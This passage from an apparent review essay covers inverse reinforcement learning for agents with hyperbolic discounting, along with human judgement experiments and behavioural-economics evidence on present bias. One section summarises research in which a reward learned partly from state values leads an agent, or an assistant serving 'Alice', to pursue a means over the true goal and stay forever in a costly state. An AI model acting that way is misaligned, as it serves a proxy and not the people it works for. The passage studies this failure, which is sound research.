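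Their models give a reward on the move into the goal, so at the junction on the running grid the donut is immediate and the cafe has a delay of 3. With k = 1, the models make these predictions:

| Model of the walker | Predicts a stop at D2 if V is below |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, the true model | 40 |
| Exponential, γ = 1/(1 + k) = 0.50 | 80 |
| Exponential, γ = e⁻ᵏ = 0.37 | 201 |

The last row shows an older approximation called the mean hazard rate. It also never misses a needed reminder, but it causes more unnecessary ones.

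In experiments on 1,000 random maps of 8 to 20 states, the program had to learn where moves lead as it went along. It helped the person more when it used the exponential model than when it used the hyperbolic one, although the hyperbolic model predicted the person's valuations more accurately. The hyperbolic model's few mistakes fell more often where the person needed a reminder. When the program knew the map, it did as well as possible with the hyperbolic model. All the people were simulated. Moore and colleagues also left out preference reversal, so they did not test help for someone who sets out for the cafe and gives in later.

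A model that is safe for timing reminders can be poor for inferring rewards. Under the same convention, a naive walker with k = 1 reaches the cafe whenever V is above 40. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 thinks anyone with V below 160 would have gone to D1, so after seeing a single walk to the cafe, they conclude that V is at least four times the true limit.

### Checking what the agents do

All these tests depend on the simulated agents actually having the bias they are labelled with. *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior* (Zatezalo, 2023), a bachelor thesis from Delft University of Technology, shows how easily this assumption can fail. The thesis uses a 6 × 6 grid with a small, a medium and a big terminal reward, and 20 per cent of the agents' choices are random. It gives the walks of exponential, naive and sophisticated agents to a standard algorithm that assumes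 noisy rationality.

For the naive and sophisticated agents, the thesis gives this value equation, where p is the probability of reaching the next state s′:

V(s) = max over a and d of { R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + p(s, s′, a) V(s′) }

The equation doesn't describe either agent. Because it maximises over the delay d as well as the action, it always picks d = 0 when the rewards are positive, and the hyperbolic discount has no effect. The value of the next state also doesn't depend on delay, so distance doesn't reduce a reward. Fixing d at some other number wouldn't help, because it would shrink every goal's reward by the same factor. On the running grid, where moves always succeed, every cell with a route to the cafe would have a value of 24 and no agent would stop at D2. The delay counter of Evans and colleagues avoids these faults because the agent can't choose it and it rises with every imagined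 step.

The thesis's plots do show its two agents acting differently, so the code must contain something missing from the equation. Zatezalo says there was too little time to fully adapt Evans and colleagues' method.

The reported numbers are also hard to interpret because they measure how similar the paths of a biased and an optimal agent are when both use the recovered rewards. This similarity peaks at 42.6 per cent for the sophisticated agent and 39 per cent for the naive one. It is neither a reward error nor a behaviour loss, and it can be low even when both paths have the same outcome. On the running grid, for example, the corridor and the detour share few cells but lead to the same meal. The thesis is a reasonable first attempt by a student at a question that few had tested, but its figures are not evidence about how well anyone can infer the rewards of hyperbolic discounters.

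Published studies need the same check. The hyperbolic agent of Chan and colleagues uses an update from earlier work. On a step without a reward, this update gives a cell the value V/(1 + kV), where V is the value of the next cell, so the reciprocal of the value grows by k with every step. A single reward loses value along a hyperbola, but two rewards keep their ranking as the agent approaches, because each step lowers both reciprocals by the same amount. On a grid with terminal rewards and reliable moves, this agent never reverses a plan. This is consistent with Strotz's result, because the weight here depends on the size of the reward as well as the delay. The short-sighted agents of Hong and colleagues are exponential discounters with a lower γ, and they never reverse a plan either. Both studies' findings concern impatience and other biases, and apply to Alice only by analogy.

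### Means mistaken for ends

In most of these grids, unlike in real life, the observer knows which cells can carry a reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what can happen when the observer lacks this knowledge. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which is true may cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. Health is a terminal goal in the paper's sense, meaning that she wants it for its own sake. This use of "terminal" is unrelated to terminal states, which end an episode.

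The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can move to an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and then to a goal state with a large reward M. The goal state sends it back to the common state. The agent can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely. If M = 20 and the agent waits an average of 15 steps in the common state, a full cycle lasts 17 steps and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. Staying in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

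Now suppose that the learned reward mixes the true reward r with the value V\*, which includes everything that a state leads to:

learned reward = (1 − β)r + βV\*

The instrumental state has a high value because the goal comes next. Its value is 16.8 above the common state's, compared with 18.9 for the goal. With these numbers, a β of 0.13 is enough to make staying in the instrumental state look best. The agent then stays there forever and loses 1 at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing has this effect once M is large enough and visits to the goal are rare enough.

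They also show how the mixing arises. A common method learns rewards from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour, and assumes that people count only the rewards within each clip. If people also count what the clip leads to, and the clips are one step long, the method recovers V\*, up to a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value. Hong and colleagues' reassurance about small errors therefore applies only to the distance between rewards, and in this example a modest error in the reward produces the worst behaviour available.

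The running grid makes it hard to see when a learner confuses means with ends. Its observer allows rewards only at the shops, so no corridor cell can be given a reward for leading to the cafe. Its clock also limits how much an agent can gain from a misplaced reward. Suppose a learner wrongly gives a reward of 3 to (0, 7), the last cell before the cafe, because people who get that far nearly always eat there. A patient agent with ten moves would reach that cell, step back, return and then go in, wasting two moves but still eating. Without the clock, it could earn more by pacing up and down outside the cafe forever. To find out whether a method confuses means with ends, a designer has to let the method place rewards on any cell, then test the result on a map where the agent can linger.

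## Comparing the model with people

Simulations can show that a method recovers the preferences of agents that fit its assumptions, but they cannot show whether people fit those assumptions. Studies with people test different claims depending on their design. Showing people a cartoon walker and asking what it wanted tests whether the model's explanations of behaviour match theirs. Having people walk the grid themselves tests whether the model predicts how they move. Studying people who wait for real rewards, without a grid, tests whether their plans reverse in the way the discount function implies.

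Success in one of these tests doesn't guarantee success in another. For example, people might all attribute Alice's last turn to temptation and be wrong about her, or they might be right about her but never behave that way themselves.

### Rating explanations of Alice's walk

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments in which people judged cartoon walkers. They assumed that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations, so human judgements could serve as a standard for the program.

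In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of an agent's walk. One group saw the walk that ends at the donut store, and the other saw the detour to the vegetarian cafe. Both groups had already seen the agent make two trips that suggested it preferred the cafe, and they knew that it was well informed about the restaurants. Each person scored four explanations from 1 to 3. The experimenters had chosen these from the most common free-response explanations in a pilot study.

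People rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation for the walk to the donut store, and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. Other explanations, such as wanting variety or liking long walks, scored lower. The detour result is more striking because it shows that people readily assume a walker foresees its own weakness.

The set-up favoured temptation as an explanation, though, because the earlier trips were evidence against a simple preference for donuts, and the agent's knowledge ruled out any mistake about which shops were open. The ratings therefore show that people find temptation a good explanation once the experimenter has removed most of the ordinary ones.

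### Explanations in people's own words

The second experiment allowed the ordinary explanations that the first had ruled out. Participants saw no earlier trips and were not told that the agent was well informed. The two donut stores could now differ in quality, and in the detour case the noodle shop was closed. Thirty-one people explained the walk to the donut store in their own words, and 40 explained the detour the same way. Evans and colleagues then sorted the answers into categories.

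Temptation was no longer the most common explanation. More people wrote that the agent didn't know about the nearer donut store, liked the farther one better, or had set out for noodles and found the shop closed. The researchers matched each type of explanation to a setting in the model. For example, they represented "Didn't know the nearer store was open" as the agent assigning a probability of less than 0.15 to the store being open. They then calculated how probable the observed walk was under each setting. For both walks, the same three explanations ranked highest in the model and among participants, and false beliefs and preferences ranked above time inconsistency in both.

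With four properties to rank, agreeing on the top three is the same as agreeing on which comes last. That would happen by chance one time in four for each walk, so the match is encouraging but not strong evidence.

People may also have arrived at this ranking differently from the model. Temptation scores low in the model because even a naive agent makes this walk only within a narrow range of utilities. The score leaves out how common each property is, but someone who writes that Alice overlooked a shop may be thinking of how often people overlook shops. If one property makes the walk five times as probable as another does but is five times as rare, the two explanations are equally good, but the model's score would still put the first well ahead.

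### Fifty people and three walks

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the agent eat at the donut store twice and reach the cafe once, by the detour, and then said which restaurant it preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54 per cent (95 per cent interval ±7 points) chose the cafe, close to the model's probability of 0.59.

That interval runs from 47 to 61 per cent. It includes 50, so even on these figures the participants may have been evenly split. The correct interval is probably about twice as wide. If 27 of 50 people chose the cafe, the standard error is

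√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

and a 95 per cent interval is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points either way. The paper doesn't explain where its 7 comes from. It matches one standard error almost exactly, so the likeliest explanation is a labelling mistake. A true 95 per cent interval of 7 points would have taken about 195 participants.

If 50 people answered by tossing a coin, there would be about a one in three chance that at least 27 of them chose the cafe. An experimenter would need around 240 people to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true share of 59 per cent from an even split.

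Even with a larger sample, the two figures would be hard to compare, because 54 per cent is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If every participant had been 59 per cent confident in the cafe and had named the likelier restaurant, all 50 would have chosen the cafe. The figures should match only if people choose each answer with a probability equal to their confidence in it. Asking each participant for a probability would be a cleaner test.

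The experiment is evidence against the idea that everyone judges preferences by counting meals, since nobody using that rule would have chosen the cafe. Evans and colleagues make the stronger claim that they found little support for a model in which the option chosen most is the one valued most. But 23 of the 50 participants gave the answer this model predicts.

### Mazes and changes of goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum collected graded judgements in their 2009 maze experiments. Sixteen people watched a dot move across a grid 17 cells wide and 9 high, with three marked goals and a wall in the way. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall had a gap. If the dot went round the wall when the gap offered a shorter route to goal B, people gave B a low rating. The same reasoning makes the nearer donut store important on the restaurant grid,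 since a walker who wanted that goal would have gone another way.

A second group, of 16 people, saw longer paths and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment. A third group, of 23, saw one or more complete paths and predicted the route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between people's average answers and the outputs of four models, where 1 is a perfect match.

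| Model of the walker | Judging during the walk | Judging an earlier moment | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| A goal guessed from the last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No model fit people's judgments best in every task. In the first two tasks, people judged as if walkers could change their minds, and in the third, as if walkers had regular stops on their route. The rule that uses only the last move came close to the best model in the first two tasks, because the models make similar predictions on most paths. Most of the difference came from a handful of paths, which is a reason to test people on paths where the models' predictions differ.

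The model with changing goals offers another explanation of Alice's walk, which Evans and colleagues left out of their program. She may have wanted the cafe and then changed her mind for no reason connected with distance. The running grid can distinguish this from hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a walker heading for the cafe has a one in ten chance after each step of switching to donuts for good. On 34 per cent of walks, it switches by the time it reaches the junction and ends at D2. On another 12 per cent, it passes D2, switches at one of the next two cells and turns back. A naive hyperbolic discounter without noise never turns back after passing D2, because every step brings it closer to the cafe and farther from the donut.

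### Walkers who make mistakes

Later experiments tested whether people allow for other kinds of error. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models a walker that plans only a few steps ahead, carries out those steps and then plans again. It sometimes takes a step it didn't plan. The walker has to collect one of three gems on a grid. The gems may be behind locked doors, and each key works only once.

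In one of the 16 walks, the agent wants a red gem behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door when it should have collected two more keys, and gets stuck at the second. The 18 people in the analysis recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although it could no longer reach it. At that moment, a softmax model that assumes perfect planning assigned less probability to the red gem and more to a yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. An observer who overestimates how well people plan will make the same mistake of inferring their goals from where they end up.

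Across all the walks, the model with planning errors and slips had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average judgements. It beat the softmax model on failed and short-sighted plans, but did slightly worse on walks whose only errors were slips. Alanqary and colleagues tried six values of α for the softmax model and the lowest, 0.125, fit best, so an even noisier version might have done better.

A repeat of the test, with 27 people and an agent that stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, gave a correlation of 0.86. When the agent spelled "paer", people understood that it wanted "pear", but the softmax model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The softmax model did well on planning mistakes that the agent could undo in a move or two, though, since these look much like slips.

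Participants didn't have to notice a mistake to infer the goal. When asked afterwards about two of the walks, they never reported a mistake where there was none, but they missed 19 per cent of real mistakes on the grid and 30 per cent with the blocks, where they correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. People could likewise infer that Alice wanted the cafe without any idea of how she discounts. Agreement between people's inferences about goals and the model's is therefore weak evidence that people understand the bias in the way it is modelled. Alanqary and colleagues leave open which biases, such as time inconsistency, people understand intuitively.

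### Judging a walker and being one

All of these experiments concern what people think about someone else. Ericson and Laibson, drawing on work by Fedyk, note that people predict others' preference for immediate rewards better than their own. A person could look at the map, correctly predict that Alice will give in at the donut store, and then take the same route expecting to walk past the store.

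A person can judge Alice well and still be a naive agent in the model's sense. Judgement experiments can't show how many people are naive, because they test people's views of others and naivety is a mistake about oneself. They also can't show that an inference is correct. If most people share a wrong theory of temptation, a program that matches their answers will make the same wrong inferences. Evans and colleagues recognise this problem and say that finding an alternative to human judgements is a priority for later work.

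### People who walk the grid

Studying people's own paths would avoid this problem, as long as the walk includes a temptation. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposes one way to use such paths, though without delayed rewards. The study would estimate how error-prone each of 20 people is, then use the opening part of eight new walks by each person to predict where each walk ends. The grid-world data had not yet been collected when the paper was written.

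Having people steer a figure around the running grid would not by itself test hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a donut earns 10 points and the cafe 24, and the experimenter pays for the points at the end of the session. Eight steps take a few seconds, and the payment comes at the same time either way, so participants have nothing to discount and should go to the cafe. Anyone who stopped at D2 would more likely be bored or confused than tempted by the donut.

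A real test would need rewards that people enjoy immediately and steps that take time. Thirsty participants could play for juice, with each step lasting a minute and the juice arriving as soon as they entered a shop. The experimenter would also have to keep everyone in the room for the same length of time, or the nearer shop would also appeal to people who wanted to go home early. Some participants would choose a whole route at the start, with no chance to revise it, while others would choose at every cell. If more people in the first group reached the cafe, that would mean people in the second group were changing their plans along the way. Asking the second group at the start where they expected to end up would show how many of them foresaw the change.

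*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, by Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), takes a step towards behaviour in richer tasks, though so far only with simulated drivers. It looks for biases in attention. A driver can't keep every object on the road in mind, so it forms a simplified picture containing some of them and plans as if the rest weren't there. The driver is more likely to choose a picture that leads to good driving and contains few objects, but it may also habitually notice or ignore certain things, such as ice. The observer knows what the driver wants and tries to infer these habits.

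One test uses a driving grid with terminal rewards. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, hitting a parked car gives −100, and both end the episode. Hitting a traffic cone gives −10, and on ice the car slips sideways 40 per cent of the time. In one example, a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one patch and avoids the next, while a driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

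Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits, each making 125 trips. Their method recovered the habits concerning ice and cones fairly well, but did worse on parked cars. Ignoring a parked car has such bad consequences that drivers tend to keep it in mind whatever their habits, so their trips look alike. The same difficulty arises on the restaurant grid when the cafe is so good that even an impatient walker never stops for a donut.

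They also applied a standard method, which assumes full attention, to 100 trips by a driver who tends to ignore ice. They let the method add a bonus for driving on ice, and they fitted its noise and discount rate too. Even so, the fitted driver mostly used the first of two icy patches and sometimes failed to reach the goal, while the original driver used both patches about equally often. Changing the rewards therefore can't always reproduce the effects of a bias.

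For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues took ten scenes from a dataset of recorded traffic and put a simulated driver among cars that followed the paths of real ones. They recovered the habits of 215 such drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. The people in the recordings served only as surrounding traffic, and the researchers call a test on human behaviour an important next step. The simulated drivers also form one picture at the start of a trip and keep it, so, unlike Alice, they never change their minds on the way.

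### Money and effort

A good deal of evidence indicates that how people treat delay depends heavily on what they are waiting for. Economists usually measure the extra weight people give the present with β, the first parameter of the β-δ discount function, where β = 1 means no extra weight.

Experimenters long relied on asking people to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) compared such choices with choices about when to do real work, and found very little time inconsistency for money and more for effort. Ericson and Laibson give the estimates as β = 0.97 for money and 0.89 for effort. At 0.89, people treat a task they must do now as about 12 per cent worse than the same task later.

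People don't usually consume a payment when it arrives, which may be why the money results are so weak. Ericson and Laibson cite an experiment in which only about half of the people who chose a smaller cheque now over a larger one two weeks later cashed it within those two weeks. They also cite a study of tax rebates, in which households spent only 20 to 40 per cent of the money on non-durable goods in the first three months. A choice between payments can reflect whether someone trusts the experimenter, or how easily they can borrow, as much as how they value pleasures over time.

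Cerrone et al. (2026) still describe present bias as well documented for effort but often small or statistically insignificant for money. This difference complicates attempts to measure how well people foresee their own bias. In one design, people choose how much to work at different wages and predict their later choices. The gap between their predictions and their behaviour measures their naivety. But Cerrone et al. point out that this method assumes people have the same bias and the same foresight for work and for wages.

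Present bias also seems to depend on certainty. In an experiment by Reddinger (2025), workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and again just before the work started. Their present bias was far greater when the consequences of a choice were certain. Every reward on the running grid is certain, so an estimate based on choices with uncertain consequences may understate the temptation there.

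Ericson and Laibson point out that someone who agrees to extra work next week can make room for it by doing less elsewhere, while today's plans may already be fixed. A person with no present bias might then put work off because next week is more flexible.

### Snacks and juice

Food comes closest to Alice's situation. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), which Ericson and Laibson describe, people chose one of six snacks for delivery a week later. Two were healthy and four, such as chocolate bars, were not. When the week was up, the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again. These are the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack:

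| Time of day, for choosing and eating | Chosen a week ahead | Chosen on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| After lunch, when people are full | 26 | 70 |
| Late afternoon, when people are hungry | 78 | 92 |

The same people made the same decision twice, which is the strongest form of evidence for a reversal. They planned as Alice does at her front door and chose as she does outside the donut store. The table also shows that hunger raised the share of unhealthy choices made a week ahead from 26 to 78 per cent, a bigger change than the week's delay produced. The grid leaves out this effect, since a donut has the same utility whether or not the walker has just had lunch.

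The on-the-spot figure for people who had eaten is also hard to interpret on its own. Someone picking at random would take an unhealthy snack 67 per cent of the time, because four of the six were unhealthy. The 26 per cent is the surprising number, and it shows that these people had planned to eat well.

In another experiment that Ericson and Laibson report, McClure and colleagues gave thirsty people salty snacks and offered them squirts of juice or water. The participants strongly preferred a drink now to a larger one five minutes later, but were much more patient when choosing between a drink in 20 minutes and a larger one in 25. The researchers estimated β at 0.52, counting even a one-minute delay as the future.

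Estimates from everyday behaviour vary just as widely. The table converts some of the estimates that Ericson and Laibson collect into predictions for a walker who can have a donut worth 10 now or the cafe's meal later. It assumes δ = 1, so the walker takes the donut if the meal is worth less than 10/β.

| Choices behind the estimate | β | Gives in if the cafe is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| Payments of money | 0.97 | 10.3 |
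| Calories eaten by people on food stamps | 0.96 | 10.4 |
| Food eaten by pensioners short of cash | 0.91 to 0.94 | 10.6 to 11.0 |
| Effort | 0.89 | 11.2 |
| Squirts of juice or water | 0.52 | 19.2 |
| Household saving and borrowing | 0.5 | 20.0 |

A walker who discounted donuts as people discount effort would be tempted only if the two meals were almost equally good, while one who discounted them as people discount juice would give in even if the cafe were nearly twice as good. The estimates come from different populations and methods, so some of the spread may reflect those differences rather than the rewards. Still, this literature doesn't provide a single human value of β to use in a grid world.

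### Whether hyperbolic discounting is the right account

By 2018, Ericson and Laibson considered it settled that exponential discounting doesn't describe people accurately, but they thought the explanation was still open. They introduced the broader term "present-focused preferences" for any tendency to choose more impatiently for now than for later. They avoided the word "bias" because it assumes that the behaviour is a mistake.

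Hyperbolic discounting, β-δ discounting and the imperfect foresight discussed earlier all belong to this family. Another rival explanation is that people discount normally but find it unpleasant to resist temptation. Such a person is tempted by candy within reach but not by candy next week, so they would choose fruit for next week if the choice were binding. If they could change their mind later, they would rather plan on candy, because having to resist it would spoil their enjoyment of the fruit. Their choices differ over time, but their preferences are consistent because what they want in each situation never changes.

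A person who foresees these costs would avoid passing D2, as the sophisticated discounter does. A person who overlooks them would walk up the corridor and go in for a donut. Ericson and Laibson say that the second person would look nearly the same as a naive present-biased one, so watching more people reverse their plans may not show which theory is right.

On the running grid, a lock on D2 could help distinguish the model from people. With k = 1 and a cafe worth 30, a hyperbolic discounter resists the donut whether it is naive or sophisticated, so, random errors aside, it would pay nothing to have D2 locked. A person who finds resisting unpleasant would reach the cafe without the lock too, but would still pay for it to make the walk more comfortable.

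Real offers of this kind have produced mixed results. Ericson and Laibson report that people in experiments often accept restrictions on their own later choices, but that most won't pay for them. One exception they cite is Schilbach's study of rickshaw drivers in India, in which about a third gave up roughly 10 per cent of their daily income for a week so that some of their pay would depend on staying sober. Those drivers evidently expected to be tempted, but their choice is compatible with either theory.

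Some apparent reversals may not involve a change in preferences. In the marshmallow experiments, a child could eat one sweet now or wait for the experimenter to come back and get two. Some children waited for a while and then gave up. Ericson and Laibson cite an argument by McGuire and Kable that these children may have been learning how long the wait would be. A child who expects a short wait and is still alone after ten minutes has reason to think the wait will last much longer. Giving up is a sensible response to this new information, and the definition of dynamic inconsistency excludes such responses. Learning can't explain why the agent on the running grid turns into D2, because the agent knows the distance to the cafe from the start, but a person in an unfamiliar street might well be learning the distance on the way.

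People also sometimes prefer to wait for something good. They would rather have a kiss from a film star in a few days than at once, apparently because they enjoy looking forward to it. A discount function that falls with delay cannot produce this preference if the kiss is the only reward. To represent the preference on a grid, a designer would also have to reward the walker for anticipation.

### Why a step is not a measured delay

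Even if people did discount hyperbolically, the k in a grid simulation would not be a human discount rate, because it is measured per step and a step has no duration until someone assigns one. If each step on the running grid takes ten seconds, a day contains 8,640 steps. At k = 1, the walker would then value a donut tomorrow at about one nine-thousandth of a donut now, and would never buy food for the next day's breakfast.

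Redrawing the map can also change the result. Suppose a designer splits every cell in two along the direction of travel, so that the streets stay the same length but each distance takes twice as many steps. If k stays at 1, the range of cafe values for which a naive agent ends at D2 shifts from 18–25 to 18.9–30, even though the walker and the neighbourhood are the same. The designer has to halve k to restore the old behaviour.

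Stating how long a step takes sets the unit of time, but the hyperbola still doesn't fit how people discount. Ericson and Laibson report that Augenblick, in a 2018 study of effort, found a discount factor of 0.91 for a delay of one day and 0.87 for one week. The hyperbola matches the first figure if k is about 0.1 per day, but it then gives 0.59 after a week. Matching the second figure requires a k of about 0.02. The measured discount factor fell quickly over the first day and then far more slowly than the hyperbola allows.

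If a step on the running grid lasted a day and the walker used these measured weights, it would enter D2 from the junction only if the cafe were worth less than about 10.5. With k = 1, the limit is 25. The strong temptation in the simulations therefore comes from a value of k that makes plans reverse within a few steps. That value is not based on any measurement of people.

The β-δ function avoids some of this trouble, but the modeler must decide how long "now" lasts. Models of household saving often use periods of a year, so anything consumed within the year counts as immediate. Alice's donut and her cafe meal would then both be immediate, β would apply to neither, and she would have no reason to turn. The same is true if "now" lasts a few hours. Present bias can explain her walk only if "now" is shorter than the rest of the way to the cafe, which might be a few minutes. The juice experiment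 suggests that "now" can be that short for a thirsty person with a drink in reach, but it was a brain-imaging experiment and did not require participants to walk past the juice.
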